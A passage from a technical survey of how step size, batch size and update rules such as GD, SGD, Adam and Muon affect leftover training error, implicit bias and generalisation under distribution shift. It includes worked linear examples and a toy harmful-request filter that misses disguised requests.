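where U is twice the average of xxᵀ over the new inputs. The second formula holds if the solution itself is correct on the new inputs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, make the same assumption. Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels does not.

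In the two-point example, with training inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), T is diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that two runs both stop at a training loss of 0.02, one with all its error on the steep axis and the other with all its error on the shallow axis. The first error must be 0.1, because ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02, and the second must be 0.2, because ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02. Their losses on new inputs depend on U:

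| New inputs, equally common | U | Loss with error 0.1 on the steep axis | Loss with error 0.2 on the shallow axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 1) | diag(16, 1) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Neither convergence direction is better in general. If the inputs do not change, the two runs have equal loss. If the new inputs vary equally along both axes, the run whose leftover error lies in the steep direction has a quarter of the other's loss. If the first feature is twice as large as in training, the same run has four times the other's loss.

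Nakkiran gives the general rule for the case where T and U have the same eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has a ratio, which is its eigenvalue in U divided by its eigenvalue in T. At training loss ε, the loss on new inputs can be as low as ε times the smallest ratio and as high as ε times the largest.

When the eigenvectors differ, errors in different directions can add up or cancel. If every new input is (1, 1), for instance, errors of 0.1 and −0.1 on the two axes cancel. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) capture these interactions in an "overlap matrix", which measures how strongly the kernel's eigenfunctions, uncorrelated on the training distribution, vary together on the new one. Using 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, they reweighted the test images to make the predicted error as low or as high as possible. Both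 kernel regression and a wide neural network then had lower error on the favourable weighting than on the original distribution, and higher error on the unfavourable one. The kernel theory describes fully trained models, whose errors come from limited data rather than early stopping, but it shows that a shift can also reduce the effect of a model's errors.

### Large steps in kernel classification

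Beugnot and colleagues turned Nakkiran's two-dimensional example into a theorem about kernel models. Their training loss is quadratic, with curvature matrix T and its minimum at θ*. They evaluate the result with a second quadratic loss, which has curvature matrix U and its minimum at ν*. They compare two runs of full-batch GD from the same starting point, one with a small constant step size and one with a large one. Each run stops as soon as its training loss falls to α.

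The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The problem fits in a space with as many dimensions as there are training examples, and the eigenvalues of T there are positive and distinct.
- The small step size is below 2/(σ₁ + σₙ), and the large one is between that value and 2/σ₁.
- The starting point has some error in both the steepest and the shallowest direction.
- The target α is low enough for each run's error to line up with its extreme direction, but at least four times the loss of θ* under the second bowl.

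Let κ_T be the condition number of T, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and let κ_U be the same for U. If R is the loss under the second bowl, then

R(large step) ≤ 34 (κ_U/κ_T) R(small step)

A simplified version of the proof explains the ratio. In this version, the two bowls have the same minimum, each run's error lies exactly along its extreme direction, and both matrices are scaled so that their largest eigenvalue is 1. The large-step run has training loss at most α along a direction of curvature 1, so its squared error is at most 2α and its new loss is at most α. The small-step run stops with training loss at least α/2 along a direction of curvature 1/κ_T, so its squared error is at least ακ_T. Since U has curvature at least 1/κ_U in every direction, the small-step run's new loss is at least ακ_T/(2κ_U). Dividing the large-step bound by the small-step bound gives 2κ_U/κ_T.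 The larger constant, 34, allows for imperfect alignment and for the distance between the two minima.

This bound guarantees an advantage for large steps only if κ_T is more than 34 times κ_U. In the first row of the table the factor is 34 × 1/4 = 8.5, which guarantees no advantage, although the true ratio is 1/4. In the second row the factor is 136, and the run with the steep error is four times worse. The bound is loose partly because it uses only the two condition numbers and ignores whether the steep directions of T and U coincide. A larger κ_T strengthens the guarantee but narrows the range of suitable step sizes roughly in proportion.

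Beugnot and colleagues expect little benefit in ordinary regression. The training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so as the training sample grows, T approaches U and κ_U/κ_T approaches 1. T and U can still differ if the inputs shift or if the developers add altered copies of examples to the training data.

Classification is different even without a shift, because only the sign of the output matters. Suppose that ν* gives every input an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least m. If no feature vector is longer than C, then replacing ν* by θ changes each output by at most C times the distance between θ and ν*. Any θ closer to ν* than m/C therefore classifies every input correctly. Beugnot and colleagues conclude that plain distance from ν* is a good proxy for classification error. This distance treats all directions alike, so U is the identity matrix, κ_U is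 1 and the factor in the bound becomes 34/κ_T.

Distance is a conservative proxy because it bounds the change in output for the worst possible input, whereas ordinary accuracy depends on the inputs that actually occur. A large error along a direction in which those inputs barely vary may change few classifications, so distance is more informative about inputs that an adversary chooses than about everyday ones.

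Beugnot and colleagues tested the idea on features that a convolutional kernel network extracted from MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used 1,000 training images and a Gaussian kernel that reached 98.5% test accuracy. As the step size approached 2/σ₁, more of the leftover error lay along the steepest direction, the distance from the solution fell and test accuracy rose. The improvement appeared only in a narrow range of step sizes. It was larger for kernels with a higher condition number, as the theorem predicts, and it shrank as the target training loss fell.

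For the comparison across target losses, Beugnot and colleagues set the large step size to 0.99999 times 2/σ₁. They chose this value by experiment because step sizes in the theorem's own range converged very slowly. Even at this value, the error along the steepest direction takes about 35,000 steps to halve. The experiment supports the mechanism in a realistic kernel model, but few practitioners would train one this way.

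### Longer training and untouched directions

The loss on new inputs is at most the training loss times a fixed number, the largest value of δᵀUδ/δᵀTδ. Training for longer therefore shrinks the difference between the runs. If both runs in the worked example continue to a training loss of 0.0002, their errors shrink to 0.01 and 0.02. With U equal to the identity, their losses on new inputs are 0.00005 and 0.0002. The second is still four times the first, but the difference has fallen from 0.015 to 0.00015.

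The gap closes more slowly if the solution is itself wrong on the new inputs. Let c be the solution's weights minus the correct ones. The new loss is then

½ (δ + c)ᵀU(δ + c)

which contains the cross term δᵀUc. This term shrinks only with the square root of the training loss, and it can be negative, in which case stopping early helps. As δ goes to zero, both runs still approach the same loss, ½cᵀUc, whatever their step sizes.

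Classifiers often use a loss that never reaches zero. The logistic loss, for example, keeps falling as a correct classifier's weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, study this case for linear classifiers whose training data a straight boundary can separate. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Large steps do not change this limiting direction, but they can leave or even amplify weight components at right angles to it. These components persist at any finite time and affect how closely the weights align with the largest-margin direction. Step size can therefore affect the boundary long after the classifier labels every training example correctly, although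 this effect fades in the limit.

Longer training cannot correct errors in directions where the training inputs have no component, because GD and SGD leave the weights at their starting values in those directions, whatever the batch size or learning rate. Tarmoun and colleagues note that the same is true for standard classification losses. A different random seed can change the outcome by changing the starting values. An optimiser can also change it if its updates have components outside the span of the training inputs.

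Differences between GD and SGD in a linear model must therefore come from directions that are present in the training inputs but not yet fully fitted.

### Underspecification

Leftover error is one case of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may have different leftover errors or have reached different solutions altogether. If they behave differently on other inputs, the developer cannot tell which kind of model they have by testing on data from the training distribution.

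D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best model for the training data is wrong for deployment. For example, one skin lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Because the ink carried information about the diagnosis, a model that ignored it would have scored worse in training. Identically trained models should all share such a defect, whereas underspecification should make them differ from one another.

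In one case, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and use one variant from each. Each model used a different selection of variants from these clusters. All performed similarly on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside the British group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

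The formula with T and U suggests why such models are fragile. When two variants nearly always occur together, the training data vary little along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, so T has a small eigenvalue in that direction. If the variants occur separately more often in another population, U has a larger eigenvalue in that direction, and a weight error along it that was harmless in the first population makes predictions worse in the second.

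They found similar behaviour in neural networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten models that differed only in the random initialisation of their fine-tuning varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The models were also compared on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual disease rates. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one.

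D'Amour and colleagues list step-size schedules among the choices made for convenience that can determine how a model behaves in deployment. However, these two experiments varied the input features and the random seed. They show that the training data don't fully determine a model's behaviour, so the optimiser could affect it, but they don't measure how much it does.

Later work suggests that language models have the most room to differ on rare material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. After diverging earlier in training, larger models converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

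### A safety failure that would fit

Leftover error could cause a safety failure only if some feature varied little in the training data but a lot in deployment, and training stopped before the model had learned how to respond to that feature.

As a toy example, a filter gives each harmful request a score and refuses the request if the score is above 0.5. Each request is either plainly worded, with features (1, 0), or disguised, with features (0, 1), and the correct score is 1 for both. One training request in 1,000 is disguised, but half of the requests the filter receives in deployment are. Then T is diag(1.998, 0.002) and U is diag(1, 1).

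With all weights at zero, the training loss is 1. Three steps of GD at a learning rate of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.001. The filter now gives plain requests a score of almost exactly 1, but disguised requests only 0.003. It refuses every plain request and no disguised ones, so it fails on half of the requests in use. The disguised score passes 0.5 only after about 700 steps, when the training loss is 0.00025. From then on the filter makes no wrong decisions, even though its scores are still inaccurate.

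The example fits the mechanism, but it gives little reason to think that choosing SGD over GD would prevent the failure. With single-example batches, each pass through 1,000 requests updates the plain weight 999 times and the disguised weight once. Every update multiplies the relevant error by the same factor, so no stable constant learning rate makes SGD fit the disguised requests first. The reversal that Wu and colleagues proved requires a steep direction created by one unusually long input, but the steep direction here comes from many inputs of ordinary length. Full-batch GD can fit the disguised requests first, but only at learning rates between 1 and about 1.001.

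More data would help much more. If 2% of the training requests were disguised, the filter would begin to refuse them after about 35 steps instead of 700. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2022) also finds that SGD's performance depends heavily on how well the training inputs match the target inputs. In its simulations, training on the original distribution was enough for a mild shift, a moderate shift required fine-tuning on target data, and neither approach worked well for a severe shift.

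In neural networks, the learning rate can affect unusual examples in another way. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained small networks to tell cars from trucks using full-batch GD. They waited until the steepest curvature reached 2/η, the limit of stability for learning rate η, and then continued each run at both the original rate and half that rate. Progress was faster at the original rate on artificially exaggerated images and mislabelled ones, and faster at the halved rate on typical images and those near the boundary between the classes.

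The gradients of the exaggerated images pointed largely along the steepest direction. If the loss surface were a fixed bowl, large steps would delay the fitting of such images, so the result runs against the linear theory. When Kwag and colleagues moved the images the same distance in random directions instead of a shared one, the advantage largely disappeared, so an example's distance from the rest of the data was not enough to produce it. They compared the two branches at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, not at equal training loss, so part of the difference could disappear with further training.

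Leftover error would not explain many safety failures. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so in linear terms the data contained no variation that could separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of moving right. If human raters reward harmful answers, the failure comes from the ratings themselves, and fitting them more closely makes it worse. A failure caused by leftover error should shrink as the training loss on the relevant examples falls, and so should any difference in that failure between runs with different step sizes. Developers could check this by continuing both runs and measuring the loss on those examples separately, since the average over all the data can hide a high loss on them, as it does in the toy filter.

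## Whether the eigenvalue results carry over to deep networks

The theorems about convergence directions assume that curvatures stay fixed and that each starting point leads to one solution. Neither assumption holds in a deep network, where the curvatures change with the weights and the loss has many separate minima. The step size can therefore influence which solution a run approaches, as well as the direction of the remaining error.

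### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its only training example has input 1 and label 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, so the minima form a curve. The largest curvature at a minimum, called its sharpness, is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). Minima with low sharpness are called flat. GD is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η, so at a learning rate of η = 0.5 it can settle only at minima where a² + b² is below 4.

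Let r be the error ab − 1. A GD step replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². Tiny steps leave a² − b² almost unchanged, so the starting point alone determines the solution. Large steps shrink it whenever they overshoot, which moves the run towards flatter minima. From (2.1, 0.5), a run with tiny steps ends near (2.09, 0.48), where the sharpness is 4.6. At a learning rate of 0.5, the size of the error grows from 0.05 to about 0.55 over eleven steps and then shrinks towards zero, and the run ends near (1.74, 0.57), where the sharpness is about 3.4.

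In a linear model, the step size could not have changed the solution. Here it did, but both solutions multiply the input by 1, so they make the same prediction for every input. A flatter minimum can therefore be the same function with different parameter values.

A kernel approximation misses these effects because it replaces the network's output with its first-order expansion around the starting weights, which is linear in the weights and has fixed curvatures. In the example, the curvature would stay at its starting value of 4.66, and GD at a rate of 0.5 would diverge. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with a suitable parameterisation, because their curvatures barely move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that curvature changes less in wider networks but can still change enormously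 in standard ones. In a VGG image classifier trained with nearly continuous steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch GD at ordinary step sizes and found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or slightly above that value. They called this regime the edge of stability and found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small transformer language model.

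In one of their runs the learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights oscillated more and more widely along the steepest direction, as they would on a fixed bowl. After about 215 steps the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike. On a fixed bowl the run would then have diverged, but here the loss resumed its uneven decline. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again, so the higher rate had been holding it down.

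Avoiding this regime is impractical. To stay stable throughout training, the VGG network would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the stability threshold is only 12.5, it finished training in 329 steps.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why GD does not diverge, building on earlier work by Damian and others. Let S be the sharpness, u the steepest direction and x the current displacement along it from the average position w. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

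∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The second term produces the back-and-forth motion and averages to zero. The third term doesn't average to zero, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Subtracting it at every step moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger oscillations move them further. On a quadratic loss the sharpness is constant, so ∇S and the third term are zero, and the linear theorems therefore cannot include this effect.

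Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth path that Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the central flow. It follows the downhill gradient but removes any component that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets the speed and also limits the region of weights the run can travel through. The derivation is informal, but the flow closely predicted the weights and losses of several real networks over long runs. The flow is less accurate at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and it covers only full-batch training.

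A run at the edge of stability need not end with sharpness exactly at 2/η. In the two-weight example, the final sharpness of 3.4 is well below the threshold of 4. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such gaps are common in simple models, and constructs a function for which it proves that the final sharpness lies just below the threshold.

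### Small batches and flat minima

With SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that "batch sharpness" rose to 2/η and stayed there for a range of batch sizes, step sizes and image classifiers. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight given to those with larger gradients. Smaller batches left the full-batch sharpness lower.

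This is the closest match between the linear theory and real networks. In the two-point example too, SGD became unstable at half the learning rate of GD because single batches were steeper than the average. Randomness also plays the same role in both. When Andreyev and Beneventano added random noise to full-batch GD, the sharpness returned to 2/η, even if the noise had the same variance in each parameter as SGD's. It stayed well below 2/η only when the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. Their experiments cover image classification with plain SGD, and they don't explain what sets the exact level of the full-batch sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) takes up that question.

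*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) analyses which minima of a two-layer network are stable under SGD, random perturbations and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, which favours flat minima. The analysis uses a coherence measure that combines the geometry of the data with the similarity of the examples' gradients. In linear models too, the stability limits of SGD and GD are closer together when the examples are more alike.

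Many researchers associate flat minima with better generalisation, and small batches tend to produce both. But the two-weight example shows why sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the two are connected. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with a quasi-Newton method, using four small networks and images of handwritten digits. The quasi-Newton method chooses its steps using estimates of curvature. Its solutions were further apart than those of SGD, with higher loss barriers between them, but when both methods stopped at their lowest test loss, their average test losses were similar.

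### The river valley

Language-model developers often use a learning-rate schedule called warmup-stable-decay. After a short warmup, the learning rate stays high for most of the run and then falls quickly. The loss stays relatively high during the middle phase and drops sharply at the end, often to a lower value than a gradually declining schedule achieves.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a steep valley with a river along its floor. The river is a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. In the paper's simplest example, the loss is γx²/2 − y, so the river is the line x = 0 and flows towards larger y. Each step increases y by the learning rate η, whatever the value of x. Gradient noise keeps x away from zero, which raises the average loss by an amount roughly proportional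 to η. Doubling η therefore doubles the progress per step but also roughly doubles this extra loss. Lowering η at the end of training removes most of the extra loss and keeps the progress along the river.

They prove similar results for more general losses, but the SGD result assumes a straight river and noise that acts only across it. To look for a valley, they trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. They took two checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, after 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints were on opposite slopes of a valley. When they lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line. Both results fit the account, but measuring the loss between two checkpoints doesn't establish that the slopes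 are the steepest eigendirections or that the river follows the shallowest.

Wen and colleagues also suggest that steep directions come from ambiguous text and shallow ones from predictable text. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model learns to predict the name from the city. At the best fit, the total curvature for a city is one minus the sum of its squared name probabilities. A city where 99% of residents share one name has a curvature of about 0.02, while a city split equally between two names has 0.5. The model learned the predictable names during the high-rate phase and improved its probabilities for the ambiguous ones during the decay phase.

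The schedule resembles the one in the two-phase theorem of Wu and colleagues. In both, a high learning rate lets the run progress along shallow directions but keeps it from fitting the steep ones, and a lower rate then reduces the error along the steep directions. The river-valley model gives the plateau in the loss that practitioners see, whereas the linear theorem gives exponential growth.

However, the error along steep directions persists for different reasons. In the theorem, the steps overshoot along the steepest direction. In the river valley, the steps can be small enough to be stable, but the error persists because ambiguous text makes the gradient vary from batch to batch, even at the best fit.

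The runs also end in different places. The theorem's first phase nearly finishes fitting the shallow directions, so most of the error left when training stops is in the steep ones. A language model usually stops with much of the river still ahead, and after a full learning-rate decay it is close to the valley floor. Most of its remaining distance to a better solution should therefore lie along shallow directions, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. Stopping before the decay would leave more of the error in the steep directions. The river-valley account thus supports the theorem's description of the high-rate phase but not its prediction for a finished model.

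### Removing the steepest directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the span of a few top eigenvectors, about as many as there are classes in the data. It suggested that learning may happen mostly in these steep directions.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly. They trained small networks on 5,000 images or 1,000 sentences until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep subspace. From then on, they recomputed the subspace at every step and changed the updates. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, but fell as fast as with ordinary SGD when they removed that part. The image network was only 53% accurate when they began changing the updates, so the result was not an effect of the end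 of training.

Song and colleagues use the loss ½(1000x² + y²) to explain why the gradient aligns with steep directions. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the steep axis, even though that axis accounts for only 0.05 of the loss and the shallow axis for 0.125. A tiny displacement along a steep axis can therefore dominate the gradient even when most of the remaining improvement lies along the shallow one. In networks trained at small learning rates, the alignment disappeared as soon as they switched from SGD to full-batch GD and returned when they switched back, although the two methods followed nearly the same path.

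This weakens the FashionMNIST evidence for the linear theorem, because Wu and colleagues measured the direction of the gradient there, not the direction of the leftover error. At the point (0.01, 0.5), their measure would be about 0.998 out of 1 for the gradient but 0.001 for the error. So sampling noise could have produced the relatively high value they found for moderate-rate SGD even if the leftover error pointed along shallow directions.

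Later experiments mostly agree with Song and colleagues. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part of the updates from the start of training. Accuracy often matched or exceeded SGD's, but many runs diverged at larger learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the steep part mainly affected stability, while rescaling the rest changed the speed of training. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

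Steps along steep directions therefore do little to reduce the loss directly, but they affect the path of training. Song and colleagues found that keeping only the steep part of each step lowered the sharpness, and that removing it made the sharpness rise faster than under SGD. This fits the edge-of-stability account, in which oscillation along steep directions holds the sharpness down. They did not examine generalisation, so their results do not show that a model trained without steep steps would behave the same on new inputs.

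*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) seems to report the reverse, that training confined to the "bulk" makes no progress. But it defines its subspaces by how the final weights respond to changes in the initial weights, rather than by the curvature of the loss, so the two results concern different directions.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Work on language models often describes updates in terms of the singular directions of the weight matrices instead of the eigendirections of the loss. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by its singular value. The strongest components do not necessarily correspond to the directions in which the loss is steepest.

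Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning left the strongest singular directions and their singular values almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions much more. Reinforcement learning also left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounds away small changes, and it largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. Models trained on human preferences showed the same small rotations.

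Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids steep directions. They used "principal weights" as a proxy instead of measuring curvature, which takes a lot of compute for models that write long answers. They chose these weights, the largest entries of a matrix rebuilt from its strongest components, because earlier work had found that disturbing them sharply reduces reasoning performance.

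The size of the updates could explain part of the difference. By a standard theorem they cite, the rotation is at most the size of the change in the matrix divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values, so a small update cannot rotate the strong directions far, whichever way it points. One of their comparisons matched the two methods on mathematics performance but not on how far the weights had moved.

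They also rotated the weights in some layers in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged. Reinforcement learning then changed a different set of weights in those layers, which overlapped with the set changed without the rotation no more than expected by chance. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. But a rotation spreads a change over different weights, so the overlap would probably have fallen even if the update had the same effect on the model.

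In a third, more persuasive experiment, training only the top half of the principal weights gave the slowest learning, while training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, closely followed ordinary training. This shows that reinforcement learning makes little use of the principal weights, but not that they correspond to the steepest directions of the loss.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) adds that the weights follow a nearly straight path during this kind of reinforcement learning. Extending the path from the first 15–20% of training matched the full run's score on a mathematics test (71.6% against 71.5% for one model). A linear model would approximate such regular movement more easily than it would pretraining, but the straightness of the path doesn't show whether it runs along steep or shallow directions.

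### Leftover error in a network

Deep networks share the linear model's stability limit, and for SGD the curvature of individual batches determines that limit. Experiments also confirm that a network can make progress along shallow directions while it oscillates along steep ones. The theorem's main conclusion is that SGD at a moderate learning rate stops with its error along the steepest direction. For deep networks, this is still an assumption.

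Testing it would require comparing the weights at the stopping point with the solution that the run was approaching. In a network, unlike in a linear model, that solution depends on the learning rate used from then on. One could copy a run at the stopping point, train the copy at a low rate until its loss is nearly zero, and measure the eigendirections along which its final weights differ from those at the stopping point. None of the experiments above did this.

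Evidence at equal training loss also gives reason for caution about step size. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on synthetic tasks with different learning rates and found that most of the differences they measured disappeared when they compared the networks at the same training loss. They measured how the loss was spread over examples and how updates were divided among parameters, but not sharpness or behaviour under distribution shift, so the result is compatible with the edge of stability. Differences persisted when they changed how strongly the optimiser rescaled each parameter's step, which alters the update rule itself.

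## Update rules that end at different solutions

In a linear model with squared error, changing the learning rate or batch size of gradient descent changes the remaining error but not the solution, because every step stays within the span of the training inputs. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, and Muon, a newer alternative, transform the gradient before each step. The transformed step can leave that span, so these optimisers can reach a different solution even when the loss is a convex quadratic.

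### How each rule measures a step

GD moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size. Which direction that is depends on how one measures size. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, study a general rule called steepest descent, which can use any norm, meaning any consistent measure of a vector's size. At each step it picks the change v in the weights that minimises

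∇L·v + ½‖v‖²

The first term is the expected change in the loss, and the second is a charge for the size of the step.

If ‖v‖ is Euclidean length, the best step is −∇L, which is GD. If ‖v‖ is the largest change in any single weight (the ℓ∞ norm), then once one weight has moved by some amount, moving the others by the same amount doesn't increase ‖v‖. The best step therefore changes every weight by an equal amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope, as in sign descent. If ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, as in coordinate descent.

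Adam is closely related to sign descent. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. If both averages use only the current gradient, the result is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is its sign.

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and measures the size of a step by its largest singular value, the spectral norm. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best step of a given size points along −UVᵀ, which keeps the singular directions but makes all the non-zero singular values equal. Muon applies this rule to a running average of past gradients (momentum). A matrix with a single row or column has only one singular value, its Euclidean length, so Muon's direction differs from GD's only when the weight matrix has more than one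 row and more than one column.

### One training point

Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero, and one training example with features (2, 1) and label 1. GD moves along (2, 1) and fits the example at (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent changes both weights equally, so it moves along (1, 1) and fits the example at (1/3, 1/3). Coordinate descent changes only the first weight.

| Update rule | Measure of step size | Final weights | Prediction for (0, 3) |
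|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute changes | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| GD | Euclidean length | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Sign descent | Largest single change | (1/3, 1/3) | 1 |

All three solutions have zero training loss, and each is the smallest perfect fit in the norm associated with its update rule. The gradient is zero at each solution, so training for longer changes nothing, whereas the leftover error in the previous sections shrinks as training continues. The solutions of GD and sign descent differ along (1, −2), the direction in which the training loss is flat and GD never moves.

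Full-batch Adam also ends at (1/3, 1/3) if it converges. The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, but Adam divides by the square root of each weight's average squared gradient, which is also twice as large for the first weight, so the factor of two cancels.

The accuracy of each answer depends on how much each feature matters outside the training data. If only the first feature matters, the correct prediction for (0, 3) is 0 and sign descent has the largest error. If both matter equally, sign descent is exactly right.

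*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) has a matrix version of the example. The input is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model multiplies each entry by a matching weight and adds the results. GD again ends with diagonal weights of 0.4 and 0.2, but an idealised Muon ends with 1/3 and 1/3.

Computing exact singular directions is slow for large matrices, so the usual implementation of Muon applies a fixed polynomial to the gradient five times, which makes the singular values only roughly equal. For this input, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu show that the first diagonal entry of the resulting step is between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second when a small stabilising constant is set to zero. Evaluating the polynomial gives a ratio of about 0.62. The weights then end near 0.28 and 0.45, and the prediction for an input with 0 and 3 on the diagonal is about 1.34.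 This is about a third higher than the idealised rule's prediction of 1, and further from GD's 0.6.

Unlike in the one-point example, the gradient changes direction during training when there are more points, and steepest descent on squared error may not find the smallest fit in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show this with two training points and three weights, using a norm between ℓ1 and Euclidean length. The final weights depended on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps they were not the smallest fit in that norm.

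### Maximum margins in classification

The theory is more general for classifiers. Suppose each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·xᵢ. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit under the logistic and exponential losses. The theory therefore concerns their direction, which determines the boundary between the classes.

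The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, on separable data with the exponential loss and suitably bounded step sizes, steepest descent in any norm, from any starting point, approaches the largest possible margin in that norm. If only one direction has the largest margin, the direction of the weights converges to it.

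A sketch of the argument shows why the norm carries over. Let γ be the largest possible margin. The classifier that achieves it has norm 1 and gives every example a margin of at least γ, so a small step towards it lowers the exponential loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss. The steepest step of the same size does at least as well. After small steps whose sizes add up to S, the loss is therefore at most L₀e^(−γS), where L₀ is its starting value. No single example can contribute more than the total, so with n examples

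smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γS − log(nL₀)

Meanwhile, the norm of w has grown by at most S. Dividing the unnormalised margin by this norm gives a margin that approaches γ as S grows, because the effects of the starting point and the constant log(nL₀) become negligible.

GD is the best-known case. Soudry and colleagues, whose work Gunasekar and colleagues build on, proved that GD converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction for almost every separable dataset. This direction defines the boundary that a support vector machine is designed to find. SGD converges to the same direction, and in regression it converges to the same minimum-norm solution as GD.

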